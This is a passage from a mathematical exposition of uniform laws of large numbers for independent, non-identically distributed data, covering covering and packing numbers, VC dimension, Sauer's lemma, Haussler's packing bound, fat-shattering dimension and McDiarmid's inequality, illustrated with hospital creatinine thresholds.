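For the right-hand inequality, take a largest possible set of functions that are pairwise more than ε apart. If some f in F were more than ε from all of them, we could add f and get a larger set, which is a contradiction. So every f lies within ε of a member, and the packing is itself an ε-cover. (If M(ε) is infinite, there is nothing to prove.)

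For the left-hand inequality, take a smallest ε-cover and any set of functions that are pairwise more than 2ε apart. Each function in the set is within ε of some covering function. No two are within ε of the same covering function, because by the triangle inequality they would then be at most 2ε apart. The cover therefore contains at least as many functions as the set.

Packing numbers are often easier to bound than covering numbers. An upper bound on N(ε) seems to require constructing a cover, while an upper bound on M(ε) requires only an argument that many functions can't all be far apart. Some definitions also let a cover use functions outside F. Hur shows that this makes little difference, because any such cover at radius ε/2 can be replaced by a cover at radius ε that uses only functions in F and has no more members.

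### The single-scale bound

Take a smallest ε-cover in d_1. For any f in F, let g be a covering function within ε of f. Every sign has absolute value 1, so

|(1/n) Σ σ_i f(Z_i)| ≤ |(1/n) Σ σ_i g(Z_i)| + (1/n) Σ |f(Z_i) − g(Z_i)| ≤ |(1/n) Σ σ_i g(Z_i)| + ε.

There are only N(ε) possibilities for g, so we can apply the finite-maximum lemma. Without absolute values, the expected largest signed average over F is at most

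ε + √(2 ln N(ε) / n).

With absolute values, R̂ad(F) ≤ ε + √(2 ln(2N(ε)) / n). Kakade, in *Uniform and Empirical Covering Numbers*, calls this step discretisation.

The cover depends on the sample, which is allowed here because the only randomness left is in the signs, and they are independent of the sample. Choosing functions after seeing the data invalidated Hoeffding's inequality for a learned predictor, and the argument here would likewise fail if the cover depended on the signs.

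We can choose the radius ε to minimise the sum. A smaller ε improves the approximation but requires more functions. Hur's example is the class of Lipschitz functions on the interval from 0 to 1 that start at 0 and have slope at most L in absolute value, a class too rich to describe with a finite list of parameters. The logarithm of its covering number is roughly L/ε, even when the distance between two functions is their largest gap at any point. The two terms of the bound are then about ε and √(L/(εn)), which balance when ε is about (L/n)^(1/3). The bound therefore shrinks like n^(−1/3). Chaining, which combines many radii, recovers the faster rate n^(−1/2).

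### Thresholds on a line

The rules in the earlier example predict a return to hospital if a patient's creatinine level exceeds θ. As θ rises from below the lowest level among the n sampled patients to above the highest, the predictions change one patient at a time, so there are at most n + 1 different lists of predictions. Each outcome is a yes or a no, so two thresholds have different losses on a record exactly when their predictions for it differ. There are therefore also at most n + 1 different vectors of losses.

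If k sampled patients lie between two thresholds, the distance d_1 between their loss vectors is k/n, so the vectors are arranged like evenly spaced points on a line of length 1. Taking one threshold after every εn patients gives a cover with about 1/ε members. Spacing the thresholds twice as far apart gives a cover with about half as many.

With 10,000 records and ε = 0.001, each chosen threshold covers itself and the ten patterns on either side. That makes 21 of the 10,001 patterns, so 477 thresholds are enough. If we subtract 1/2 from each loss, symmetrisation and the single-scale bound give

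E[Δ] ≤ 2ε + √(2 ln(2N(ε)) / n) ≈ 0.002 + 0.037 = 0.039.

McDiarmid's inequality adds 0.012 for a 95% guarantee, so Δ is at most about 0.051. For a single threshold, this is slightly larger than the 0.049 found by counting every value that a 64-bit number can represent, but the new bound holds for every real θ and doesn't depend on the number format.

The bound is still loose. For the predictions themselves, the signed sums are the successive positions of a random walk with n steps. Its largest distance from the start averages about 1.25√n, so the complexity is about 0.0125. The single-scale bound on the same quantity, without subtracting 1/2, is 0.037 at the best radius. This bound treats each covering threshold separately, although neighbouring thresholds have almost the same signed sum.

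### Why the origin of the points does not matter

For thresholds, N(ε) is at most 1/ε + 1 on every finite set of points, no matter which distributions the points come from. This motivates the uniform covering number, which is the largest value of N(ε) over all choices of n points. If we can bound it, the single-scale bound holds for every sample with the same right-hand side, so it also holds after averaging over samples.

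*Uniform Inference for Kernel Density Estimators with Dyadic Data* contains a bound of this kind for data that are independent but not identically distributed. The bound takes the supremum of the covering numbers over all distributions with finitely many possible values, and uses the average distribution P̄ only to measure how large the functions are.

Bounding the covering numbers separately for each distribution would not be enough. Suppose each of three hospitals has its own ε-cover. Any function in F is close to one covering function on hospital A's records, another on B's and another on C's, so combining the covering functions in every possible way gives a cover of the pooled sample. Its size is the product of the three sizes, so the logarithms add. This is tolerable for three hospitals, but if every record has its own distribution, the sum has n terms, and ln N(ε)/n need not shrink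 as the sample grows.

The distance must also suit the class. The uniform distance between two functions is the largest gap between their values on any possible record. Hur points out that two different thresholds are always at uniform distance 1, because some creatinine level lies between them and they classify it differently. Every cover with ε < 1 is therefore infinite. When a finite uniform cover exists, it makes symmetrisation unnecessary. Replacing f with a covering function changes both its empirical risk and its average risk by at most ε, whatever the distributions, so Δ is at most 2ε plus the largest deviation within the cover. Kakade uses this argument as a warm-up before turning to empirical distances.

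Requiring a bound to hold for every set of points can make it looser than necessary. If a laboratory rounds creatinine levels so coarsely that only 30 values occur, thresholds produce at most 31 vectors, however many records there are. A covering number computed on the sample would reflect this limit, but the uniform covering number does not.

### Brackets under the average distribution

Bracketing also reduces an infinite class to a finite one, without a ghost sample. A bracket is a pair of functions l ≤ u, and it contains f if l ≤ f ≤ u at every possible record. Its size, P̄u − P̄l, is measured under the average distribution instead of on the sample. The bracketing number N_[](ε) is the smallest number of brackets of size at most ε that together contain every f in F.

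If f lies in such a bracket, then

R̂(f) − P̄f ≤ R̂(u) − P̄l ≤ [R̂(u) − P̄u] + ε,

and the same argument with l bounds the deviation in the other direction. The endpoints are fixed functions, chosen without looking at the sample, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to each of them even when the examples have different distributions. With probability at least 1 − δ,

Δ ≤ ε + √(ln(2N_[](ε)/δ) / 2n).

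For thresholds, if creatinine has a continuous distribution under P̄, the line can be cut into 1,000 intervals that each have probability 0.001. All thresholds in one interval have the same loss for any patient outside it, so l and u both equal that loss. For patients inside it, l = 0 and u = 1. This gives 1,000 brackets of size 0.001, and with 10,000 records and δ = 0.05 the bound is about 0.024, less than half of the 0.051 from covering numbers. The positions of the cuts are unknown because P̄ is unknown, but the proof only requires that they exist.

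The drawback is that bracketing numbers depend on P̄. With different distributions, P̄ can change whenever the sample grows, so a general theorem needs bracketing numbers that stay bounded for every average distribution that might arise. Thresholds meet this condition because, for any distribution on the line, about 1/ε cut points can be chosen so that each open interval between them has probability at most ε. This holds even if many patients share the same creatinine level, because that level can be a cut point. For other classes, the condition can be much harder to check than a bound on finite sets of points. The course notes *Empirical processes* (2025) cover uniform laws based on brackets and on covering numbers in separate chapters.

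Kakade compares brackets with uniform covers. A uniform ε-cover gives brackets of size 2ε, with endpoints g − ε and g + ε for each covering function g. The converse is false, because thresholds have finitely many brackets but no finite uniform cover.

### From predictors to losses

It is often easier to cover the predictors than their losses. Let H be a class of predictors that return a score h(x) for a patient with measurements x, and let φ(h(x), y) be the loss when the outcome is y. Suppose the loss is Lipschitz in the score with constant L, so that for every y,

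|φ(s, y) − φ(t, y)| ≤ L |s − t|.

Applying this to each record and averaging shows that the distance between the losses of two predictors is at most L times the distance between their scores. A cover of the predictors at radius ε/L therefore gives a cover of the losses at radius ε:

N(ε, F) ≤ N(ε/L, H).

The absolute error |s − y| has L = 1. The squared error has L = 2 when scores and outcomes lie between 0 and 1, because (s − y)² − (t − y)² = (s − t)(s + t − 2y). The transfer fails if we convert scores to yes-or-no predictions at a cut-off and count mistakes, because a tiny change in the score can change the loss from 0 to 1. We then have to cover the yes-or-no predictions themselves.

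The comparison is made separately for each record, so the loss can vary from record to record. Hospital A might penalise a missed return more heavily than hospital B, and the inequality would still hold with L equal to the largest of the losses' constants.

A similar result applies to the complexity directly, without a cover. *High-Arity Rademacher Complexity and Uniform Laws of Large Numbers* (2026) states Talagrand's contraction lemma with a separate function φ_i for each coordinate. Suppose every φ_i has Lipschitz constant at most C, and apply φ_i to the i-th coordinate of every vector. If the complexity is defined without absolute values around the signed average, this multiplies it by at most C. With absolute values the factor is at most 2C, provided that every φ_i(0) = 0. Under the first definition, the absolute errors |h(x_i) − y_i| therefore have no greater complexity than the scores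 h(x_i). This holds for any outcomes y_i, so the hospitals' different return rates can't raise the complexity of the errors above that of the scores.

### A different function for each example

The statistician David Pollard developed the theory in a setting that has this flexibility from the start. Instead of one function f applied to every example, each choice of a parameter t gives n functions, and the i-th term of the sum is f_i(Z_i, t). The vectors are now

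(f_1(Z_1, t), …, f_n(Z_n, t)),

and everything after symmetrisation is unchanged, because the covering argument only ever used the vectors. The functions can also change with n, so that they form a triangular array with n of them in the n-th row.

Symmetrisation itself needs no new proof, because we can treat the pair (i, Z_i) as the i-th record. These records are still independent, and a single function of the pair can apply f_i to Z_i. The records have different distributions even if the Z_i are identically distributed, so this approach doesn't work in a theory restricted to i.i.d. examples.

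The setting allows weights as well as example-specific losses. In the hospital data, P̄ gives hospitals A, B and C shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. To make each hospital count equally, the three can multiply the losses at A by 2/3, at B by 10/9 and at C by 5/3. The expected value of the weighted average is then the mean of the three hospitals' risks. In the finite-maximum lemma, the squared length of a vector becomes at most the sum of the squared weights, about 11,480 instead of 10,000, so the bound rises by about 7%.

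Weights do not require new covering numbers either, provided the existing bound holds for finite lists of every length. Giving a record twice the weight has the same effect on d_1 as listing it twice, and the bound already covers lists with repetitions.

Pollard built this requirement into the definition of a manageable class. The packing numbers of such a class, with ε measured relative to the size of the largest possible vector, must stay below one fixed function of ε for every sample, every n and every choice of non-negative weights. This function must also grow slowly enough as ε shrinks for chaining to work. Mandelbaum (1992), in *Convergence of Stochastic Processes*, presents Pollard's theory as an extension of Vapnik and Chervonenkis's theorem from events to functions. For instance, a bounded class is manageable if the regions under the graphs of its functions have finite VC dimension.

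## Why does a finite dimension limit the packing numbers?

On any finite set of points, at most about 1/ε thresholds can all be more than ε apart from each other. A similar limit holds for every class of yes-or-no functions with finite VC dimension. This dimension depends only on which labellings the class can produce on small sets of points.

If a class cannot produce every labelling of any set of d + 1 points, it can produce relatively few labellings of a larger set. If the class contained too many well-separated functions, they would all differ from one another on a modest random sample of points, and so would produce more labellings of those points than this limit allows.

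### Shattering and the VC dimension

A class shatters a set of k points if it produces all 2^k labellings of them. Its VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters, or infinity if it shatters arbitrarily large sets. One shattered set of k points is enough to prove that the dimension is at least k, but proving that it is at most k requires showing that no set of k + 1 points is shattered.

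The rules "predict a return if creatinine exceeds θ" have VC dimension 1. The threshold θ can be set above or below one patient's creatinine, but no threshold predicts a return for the patient with the lower creatinine and not for the one with the higher. Rules that predict a return when creatinine lies between a and b have dimension 2. They can label two patients in all four ways, but no interval contains the outer two of three patients and excludes the middle one. Halfspaces in k dimensions, which predict a return when a weighted sum of k measurements exceeds a cut-off, have dimension k + 1 (Alon, Hanneke and colleagues, 2026, *Uniform convergence at optimal rate and scale*). Convex polygons in the plane have infinite dimension because, for any number of points on a circle, the polygon whose corners are any chosen subset excludes all the others.

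The dimension can be much larger than the number of parameters. Suppose the patients are numbered 1, 2, 3, … and a rule with one parameter θ between 0 and 1 predicts a return for patient i exactly when the i-th binary digit of θ is 1. For every k, each labelling of the first k patients occurs for some θ, so this one-parameter class has infinite VC dimension.

As with thresholds, comparing predictions with outcomes does not change the number of different patterns, so the loss class has the same VC dimension as the class of predictors.

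### Pseudo-dimension

Real-valued functions do not produce labels directly, so we attach a height r_i to each point z_i and ask whether f(z_i) ≥ r_i. A class shatters z_1,…,z_k in this sense if some fixed choice of heights lets it produce all 2^k patterns of "at or above" and "below". The pseudo-dimension is the size of the largest such set. It is also the VC dimension of the regions under the graphs,

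{(z, t) : t ≤ f(z)},

because the point (z_i, r_i) belongs to the region of f exactly when f(z_i) ≥ r_i.

For example, affine functions a_1x_1 + … + a_kx_k + b of k measurements have pseudo-dimension k + 1. An affine function can take any values at the origin and the k points with one measurement equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0, so the class shatters these k + 1 points with all heights equal to 0.

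Now take any k + 2 points. The lists of values (f(z_1),…,f(z_{k+2})) span at most k + 1 dimensions, so there are coefficients c_i, not all zero, with Σ c_i f(z_i) = 0 for every f. Whatever the heights, the sum

Σ c_i (f(z_i) − r_i)

therefore has the same value for every f. A function that is at or above the heights where c_i > 0 and below them where c_i < 0 makes the sum at least 0. A function with the opposite pattern makes it at most 0. At least one of these inequalities is strict, because "below" means strictly below and some c_i is non-zero. The class can't contain both functions, so it doesn't shatter the points.

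Clipping the functions to values between 0 and 1 does not raise the pseudo-dimension. The class of clipped affine scores based on nine measurements therefore has pseudo-dimension at most 10.

### Sauer's lemma

A class of VC dimension d fails to produce at least one labelling of every set of d + 1 points. Sauer's lemma shows that these small gaps greatly reduce the number of labellings of a large set. On n ≥ d points, the class produces at most

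C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d) ≤ (en/d)^d

labellings, where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i points from n. For thresholds, this is the n + 1 found earlier. For d = 10 and n = 10,000, the natural logarithm of the bound is about 79, compared with about 6,931 for all 2^10,000 labellings. Vapnik and Chervonenkis, Norbert Sauer and Saharon Shelah all published versions of the lemma around 1970.

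One proof simplifies the set of labellings without changing its size. Let V be the set of labellings, each written as a vector of zeros and ones. Shifting V on coordinate i changes a 1 in that position to 0 in each vector, unless the resulting vector already belongs to V. No two vectors become equal, so the number of vectors stays the same.

A shift also cannot make V shatter a new set of coordinates I. If I does not contain i, the shift leaves the patterns on I unchanged. Now suppose that I contains i and that the shifted set shatters I. Each pattern on I with a 1 at i then comes from a vector that the shift left in place, which happens only if V also contains the same vector with a 0 at i. So V already contained both patterns, for every choice of values on the rest of I, and therefore already shattered I.

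We keep shifting on all coordinates until nothing changes. The process ends because every change removes a 1. In the final set W, replacing any 1 in a member with a 0 gives another member of W. So if a member of W has ones exactly in the positions I, W contains vectors with every possible pattern of zeros and ones on I. This means W shatters I, so I has at most d members. Every vector in W therefore has at most d ones, and the sum of binomial coefficients counts all such vectors, which proves the lemma.

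For example, thresholds on three points give the patterns 000, 001, 011 and 111. Shifting on the first coordinate changes nothing, because 111 would become 011, which is already present. Shifting on the second turns 111 into 101, and shifting on the third turns 011 into 010 and 101 into 100. The result is 000, 001, 010 and 100, the four vectors with at most one 1.

### Dudley's extraction argument

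Sauer's lemma already limits the packing number, since functions more than ε apart must have different patterns on the sample. But this bound grows with the sample size n. For d = 10, its logarithm rises from 79 at n = 10,000 to 125 at n = 1,000,000. Most of the additional patterns are close to existing ones, so a bound on the packing number at a fixed radius should not need to include them.

Dudley (1978), in *Central Limit Theorems for Empirical Measures*, obtained a bound that does not depend on n. Suppose M functions in a yes-or-no class are pairwise more than ε apart in d_1, so that any two differ on more than εn of the records. Draw m records at random from the sample, with replacement. The chance that all m draws miss the differences between a given pair of functions is less than

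(1 − ε)^m ≤ exp(−εm).

There are fewer than M²/2 pairs, so by the union bound, the chance that m draws leave some pair unseparated is below 1 once m is at least (2 ln M − ln 2)/ε. For ε ≤ 0.69, some whole number m no larger than 2 ln M / ε is large enough. Some selection of m records therefore separates every pair.

The M functions have M different patterns on these m records, so Sauer's lemma gives

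M ≤ (em/d)^d ≤ ((2e/(dε)) ln M)^d.

(If m < d, then M ≤ 2^m < 2^d, which is smaller than the bound we are about to obtain.) The unknown M appears on both sides. Put s = M^(1/d), so that ln M = d ln s. The inequality becomes

s ≤ (2e/ε) ln s.

The left-hand side grows faster than the right-hand side, so s cannot be very large. Writing a = 2e/ε, the inequality fails at s = 2a ln a and at every larger value, because 2 ln a < a. Hence

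M(ε) ≤ ((4e/ε) ln(2e/ε))^d.

The bound no longer depends on the sample size n. The logarithm inside the bracket remains because the number of draws needed to separate every pair grows with ln M.

The proof draws from a fixed list of records, so the draws are independent and identically distributed even if the original examples are not. The bound therefore holds for every list and limits the uniform covering number. The argument also works if we draw from any other distribution and measure the distance between two functions by the probability that they differ, as *On weak ε-nets and the Radon number* (2017) explains in a few lines. In particular, the bound limits packings measured under P̄.

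### Haussler's improvement

The computer scientist David Haussler removed the extra logarithm. For a class of VC dimension d, his theorem gives

M(ε) ≤ e(d + 1)(2e/ε)^d.

Kupavskii and Zhivotovskiy (2017), in *When are epsilon-nets small?*, report Jiří Matoušek's remark that the original proof contains an argument that "looks like a magician's trick". The argument estimates in two ways how uncertain one label remains after we have seen several others. A large packing would make this uncertainty large, but finite VC dimension keeps it small, so the packing cannot be large.

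Let V again be a set of binary vectors with VC dimension d, and draw an edge between two vectors if they differ in exactly one coordinate. The number of edges |E| is at most d|V|. Shifting proves this too, because it never reduces the number of edges. The only case that needs care is an edge between u and v in which v moves and u does not. Then u must have a 1 in the shifted coordinate, and it stays in place because V already contains u′, the vector obtained from u by changing that 1 to 0. The shifted v is a neighbour of u′, so a new edge replaces the old one.

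In the final set, every vector has at most d ones. Each edge joins a vector to another with one fewer 1, so if we count each edge at the vector with more ones, we count at most d edges per vector. *On density of subgraphs of halved cubes* (2017) applies the same shifting method to a related graph, and *Shallow Packings in Geometry* (2014) identifies this low edge density as a key property in Haussler's analysis.

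**Little remaining uncertainty.** Choose a vector at random from V, using any probabilities P(v), and reveal every coordinate except the i-th. If only one vector in V fits, the hidden coordinate is certain and its conditional variance is 0. Otherwise exactly two vectors u and v fit, and an edge joins them. That edge contributes

P(u)P(v) / (P(u) + P(v)) ≤ min(P(u), P(v))

to the expected conditional variance. Summing over all coordinates i counts every edge once.

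Every subset of V has VC dimension at most d, so the same limit on edges holds within each subset. By Hall's marriage theorem, we can therefore assign each edge to one of its endpoints so that no vector receives more than d edges. The sum of the conditional variances is then at most Σ d P(v) = d. If we choose m coordinates in random order and see all but the last, the expected conditional variance of the last is at most d/m.

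**A packing keeps the uncertainty high.** Now suppose V consists of N vectors that pairwise differ on at least εn coordinates, and choose one of them uniformly at random. Reveal m − 1 randomly chosen coordinates. By Sauer's lemma, the revealed values split V into at most

B = (e(m − 1)/d)^d

groups. Two different vectors in the same group agree on everything revealed so far, so all their differences lie among the remaining coordinates. The next random coordinate therefore separates them with probability at least ε.

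The variance of a 0–1 variable is half the probability that two independent copies differ. Two independent draws from a group of size N_j give different vectors with probability 1 − 1/N_j, so the expected variance of the next coordinate is at least (ε/2)(1 − 1/N_j). The average over groups, weighted by size, is therefore at least (ε/2)(1 − B/N).

**Comparing the estimates.** The two bounds on the variance give

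(ε/2)(1 − B/N) ≤ d/m, and hence N ≤ B / (1 − 2d/(εm)),

provided that m > 2d/ε. Take m to be 2(d + 1)/ε, rounded up. The denominator is then at least 1/(d + 1), and

B ≤ (2e(d + 1)/(dε))^d = (1 + 1/d)^d (2e/ε)^d ≤ e(2e/ε)^d.

Multiplying by d + 1 gives the theorem. If m is larger than n, we can list every record several times, which changes neither the distances nor the VC dimension.

Haussler's argument uses fewer coordinates because it doesn't need to separate every pair. For d = 10 and ε = 0.1, it uses 220 coordinates, while Dudley's needs about 1,150 to separate a packing of the largest size that his inequality allows. The natural logarithm of Haussler's bound is

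1 + ln 11 + 10 ln(20e) ≈ 43.4.

Solving Dudley's inequality numerically gives about 57.4. The single-scale bound depends on the square root of this logarithm, so it improves by about 13%. Chaining gives a rate of order √(d/n) with either packing bound, although Haussler's gives a better constant.

### The same bound from a prediction rule

Kupavskii and Zhivotovskiy also gave a short proof of the theorem. According to Alon, Hanneke and colleagues, the proof uses a prediction algorithm built on the graph described above. The assignment of edges shows how such an argument can work.

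Suppose we know a function's labels on m − 1 random records and want to predict its label on one more. At most two patterns in the class fit the known labels. If there are two, an edge joins them, and we predict the label given by the endpoint to which the edge was not assigned. The prediction is then wrong only if the edge was assigned to the function's own pattern. This happens for at most d of the m possible choices of the hidden record, so the error probability is at most d/m.

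Applying this rule to every record gives a guess at the whole function. By Markov's inequality, the guess is within ε/2 of the true function with probability at least 1 − 2d/(εm). If the true function comes from a packing of M functions that are more than ε apart, a guess this close identifies it, because no other member can be equally close. But the m − 1 known labels can form at most B different lists, so the rule can identify at most B functions from any one selection of records. Averaging over the packing and the selections gives

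M(1 − 2d/(εm)) ≤ B,

which is the inequality that Haussler's comparison produced. A packing is small because a few labels are usually enough to identify a function in it.

### How much room is left?

No bound that depends only on d and ε can have a better exponent. Suppose d clinics each have s records with different creatinine levels, and a class contains all rules that set a separate creatinine threshold for each clinic. The class can shatter a set with one record from each clinic, but no set with two records from the same clinic, so its VC dimension is d.

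These rules produce (s + 1)^d patterns on the n = sd records. To count the patterns within k records of a given one, choose how many records change in each clinic and whether the threshold moves up or down. This gives at most (2e(k + d)/d)^d patterns. Now select a pattern, remove everything within distance k/n of it, and repeat until none are left. The selected patterns form a packing of size at least

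(n / (2e(k + d)))^d.

If ε = k/n and n is much larger than d/ε, this is close to (1/(2eε))^d. Apart from the factor e(d + 1) in the upper bound, both bounds therefore have the form (c/ε)^d, with c = 2e ≈ 5.4 in the upper bound and c = 1/(2e) ≈ 0.18 in the lower bound.

That gap is large. At d = 10 and ε = 0.1, the construction guarantees about 440 separated patterns, while Haussler's theorem allows about 7 × 10^18. Even for a single threshold, where the true number is about 1/ε, the theorem gives nearly 30/ε. The difference matters much less in a deviation bound, which uses the logarithm of the number, but the theorem is not a good estimate of the number itself.

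The covers obtained from the theorem may depend on the sample, which symmetrisation allows. Shao and Tao (2026), in *A Sharp Dynamic Haussler Lemma*, study a stricter setting, where one finite family of predictors must work for every possible sequence and each predictor sees the inputs only as they arrive. Finite VC dimension is then not enough, since even thresholds on the real line have no such family whose size stays bounded as the sequence grows. Shao and Tao prove a bound of the same form, (C/ε)^d, where d is now the Littlestone dimension, which measures how many mistakes an online learner can be forced to make.

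### From sets to real-valued functions

A region under a graph turns a real-valued function into a set. Choose one of the n records at random and a height t uniformly between 0 and 1. For a given record, the point (Z_i, t) lies in exactly one of the regions of f and g when t falls between f(Z_i) and g(Z_i), which has probability |f(Z_i) − g(Z_i)|. Averaging over the records gives

P(the point lies in exactly one region) = (1/n) Σ |f(Z_i) − g(Z_i)| = d_1(f, g).

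The L1 distance between two functions is the measure of the symmetric difference of the regions under their graphs. Functions more than ε apart therefore have regions more than ε apart, and the VC dimension of the regions is the pseudo-dimension of the functions. Dudley's argument also works for functions if we draw random pairs of a record and a height instead of records alone.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Covering numbers of the VC subgraph classes* gives the argument in full for functions with values between −1 and 1. The heights then range over an interval of length 2, so a random point separates two functions with probability equal to half their distance, and the proof needs about twice as many draws. For pseudo-dimension V, the result is

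M(ε) ≤ ((8e/ε) ln(7/ε))^V.

Haussler's theorem concerns finite lists of points, so to apply it we replace the continuous range of heights with a fine, evenly spaced grid. On a grid of K heights, the share that falls between two values differs from the distance between them by at most 1/K. A finite packing therefore stays more than ε apart if K is large enough, and the theorem gives

M(ε) ≤ e(d + 1)(2e/ε)^d

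for functions with values between 0 and 1 and pseudo-dimension d. For the clipped affine scores based on nine measurements, ln M(0.1) is at most 43.4, whether there are a thousand records or a billion. If the loss is the absolute error, the earlier Lipschitz comparison gives the losses a cover of the same size.

The bound for the L1 distance also holds for the L2 distance if we replace ε with ε². For functions with values between 0 and 1, d_2² ≤ d_1, so functions more than ε apart in d_2 are more than ε² apart in d_1. The replacement at most doubles the leading term of the bound's logarithm, d ln(1/ε).

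### Fat-shattering and infinite pseudo-dimension

The pseudo-dimension depends on whether functions lie above or below chosen heights, even when the differences are too small to affect a risk estimate. *Scale-sensitive Dimensions, Uniform Convergence, and Learnability* (Alon, Ben-David and colleagues, 1997) gives an example: the class of all functions on the positive integers whose value at x lies between 0 and e^(−x). With heights e^(−x)/2, the class shatters every finite set, so its pseudo-dimension is infinite. But all the functions are close to 0 beyond the first few points, so for every ε > 0 the class has a finite ε-cover in the uniform distance.

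The fat-shattering dimension, which Michael Kearns and Robert Schapire introduced, ignores differences below a chosen scale. At scale γ > 0, a class shatters z_1,…,z_k if there are heights r_1,…,r_k such that, for every pattern of high and low, some f satisfies

f(z_i) ≥ r_i + γ where the pattern is high, and f(z_i) ≤ r_i − γ where it is low.

The dimension at scale γ is the size of the largest such set. In the example, a point x can belong to such a set only if e^(−x) ≥ 2γ, so for small γ the dimension is ln(1/(2γ)) rounded down. At γ = 0.01, the dimension is 3.

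A more practical example is a risk score that can be any non-decreasing function of creatinine, with values between 0 and 1. Suppose the class shatters several patients at scale γ. For each pair of patients with neighbouring creatinine levels, some function in the class must be at least γ above the height for the lower level and at least γ below the height for the higher one. The function cannot decrease, so the second height must exceed the first by at least 2γ. At most 1/(2γ) such heights fit between γ and 1 − γ, so the dimension is 10 at γ = 0.05. The pseudo-dimension is infinite because 1/(2γ) grows without limit as γ shrinks.

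Alon, Ben-David and colleagues proved that, for bounded functions and i.i.d. examples, the uniform law holds if and only if the fat-shattering dimension is finite at every scale γ > 0. Under this law, the uniform deviation tends to 0 at a rate that does not depend on the distribution. An example like the memorising classifier shows why the dimension must be finite. If it is infinite at scale γ, we can choose a shattered set much larger than the sample and draw the examples uniformly from it. Some function in the class is low at every sampled point and high at every other point in the set, so for a large sample its empirical mean is below its expected value by about 2γ or more.

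The proof of sufficiency rounds the functions to finitely many values and generalises Sauer's lemma to the rounded class. The distance between two functions is now their largest gap at a sampled point, and the logarithm of the resulting covering number grows at most like (ln n)² on any n points. Since (ln n)²/n tends to 0, symmetrisation and the single-scale bound give a uniform law. These last steps also work for independent examples with different distributions, so finite dimension at every scale is sufficient for them too. It is also necessary for a guarantee that covers all choices of P_1,…,P_n, because those choices include identical distributions.

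Let g be the full gap between the high and low values, 2γ in the definition above. If the dimension is finite at gap g, the 1997 theorem guarantees deviations no larger than about 12g in large samples. *Scale-Sensitive Shattering* (Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues, 2026) sharpened this by proving that the smallest error that can be guaranteed for a class in the limit is exactly the value of g above which its dimension is always finite. It also confirmed the 1997 paper's conjecture that, if the dimension is finite at every scale, the logarithm of the covering number at any fixed radius grows no faster than ln n.

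Alon, Hanneke and colleagues then found the best general rate at this scale. For functions with values between −1 and 1 and dimension d at gap g, order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² examples are enough for an error of at most g + ε with probability 1 − δ. Their proof bounds the L2 covering number at radius g/2 + ε independently of n, and the logarithm of the bound is at most of order d (ln(e/ε))³. No such bound is possible in general at radii below g/2. For example, the class of all functions with values strictly between 0 and g has dimension 0 at gap g, but the number of functions needed to cover it on n points at such a radius grows exponentially with n.

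The theorem is stated for i.i.d. examples, but its upper bound also holds for independent examples with different distributions, because the covering bound applies to every list of points and no later step in the proof uses identical distributions.

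## What is the complete bound, and how many examples does it need?

Symmetrisation, covers and Haussler's packing bound combine into one theorem. Let Z_1,…,Z_n be independent, with Z_i drawn from P_i, and let F be a class of functions with values between 0 and 1 and pseudo-dimension d. Write

K(ε) = e(d + 1)(2e/ε)^d

for Haussler's bound, which limits the size of the smallest ε-cover of F on every finite list of points. Assume also that the suprema in the proof are measurable, a condition that most classes in practice satisfy. Then for every t between 0 and 1,

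P(Δ > t) ≤ 8 K(t/8) exp(−nt²/128),

and for every ε and δ between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

Δ ≤ 2ε + 2√(2 ln(2K(ε)) / n) + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

Neither right-hand side depends on any of the distributions P_i. The two inequalities give the same kind of guarantee, but their proofs differ and they give very different numbers.

### The tail bound

The tail form of symmetrisation bounds P(Δ > t) by four times the probability that some signed average (1/n) Σ σ_i f(Z_i) exceeds t/4 in absolute value. We hold the sample fixed and take a smallest cover of F with radius t/8 in the distance d_1. If the signed average of f exceeds t/4 in absolute value, then the signed average of the nearest covering function exceeds t/8 in absolute value, because the two averages differ by at most t/8.

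For one covering function g, the terms σ_i g(Z_i) are independent, have mean 0 and lie between −1 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality gives

P(|(1/n) Σ σ_i g(Z_i)| > t/8) ≤ 2 exp(−2(nt/8)² / 4n) = 2 exp(−nt²/128).

The union bound multiplies this by N(t/8), the number of covering functions, and averaging over samples gives

P(Δ > t) ≤ 8 E[N(t/8)] exp(−nt²/128).

This is the form associated with Pollard and Haussler. Replacing N(t/8) with K(t/8) completes the proof. The condition nt² ≥ 2 is no longer needed, because the bound is trivial for smaller t.

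### McDiarmid's inequality

The other proof first bounds the expected value of Δ and then shows that Δ rarely exceeds it by much. Symmetrisation and the single-scale bound give

E[Δ] ≤ 2ε + 2√(2 ln(2K(ε)) / n).

For the second part, let g be a function of n independent variables, and suppose that changing the i-th variable alone never changes g by more than c_i. McDiarmid's inequality states that for every s > 0,

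P(g − E[g] ≥ s) ≤ exp(−2s² / Σ c_i²).

To prove it, reveal the variables one at a time and track the expected value of g given what we have seen so far. This running expectation starts at E[g] and ends at g. Let V_i be its change when we reveal Z_i. Given the earlier variables, V_i has mean 0. It also lies in an interval of length at most c_i, for the following reason. If Z_i turns out to be z, the new expectation is the average of

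g(Z_1, …, Z_{i−1}, z, Z_{i+1}, …, Z_n)

over the variables not yet revealed. Since these are independent of Z_i, we average over the same distributions P_{i+1},…,P_n for every value of z. Changing z therefore changes the average by at most c_i.

Hoeffding's lemma bounds the conditional expectation of exp(λV_i) by exp(λ²c_i²/8), whatever values the earlier variables take. Multiplying these bounds and choosing λ as in Hoeffding's inequality gives the result. The proof uses no relation between P_i and P_j, so the distributions may all differ.

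Independence is essential, though. Suppose one fair coin toss decides all n examples, so that a function's losses are either all 0 or all 1. Changing one entry still changes the mean by only 1/n, but the mean is always 1/2 away from its expected value. Revealing Z_1 determines every later example, so it can move the running expectation by far more than 1/n.

For the uniform deviation Δ, each c_i is 1/n, as before, so Σ c_i² = 1/n. Therefore Δ exceeds E[Δ] by √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)) or more with probability at most δ. This completes the proof.

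McDiarmid's inequality uses the range of the losses but not their variance. For its Bernstein-type bound, *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* instead uses an inequality that follows from a 2005 result by Klein and Rio, which also holds when the examples have different distributions.

The range condition can be relaxed as well. *A One-Sided McDiarmid-Type Inequality for Heavy Tails via Reverse KL Tensorization* (2026) assumes only that the losses are non-negative and have uniformly bounded p-th moments for some 1 < p ≤ 2. Its uniform risk bound covers infinite classes and uses the ordinary sample mean, without truncating large losses. The bound limits how far the true risk can exceed the empirical risk, which is the direction that matters when deciding whether to use a predictor. Unlike the theorem above, it is stated for i.i.d. examples.

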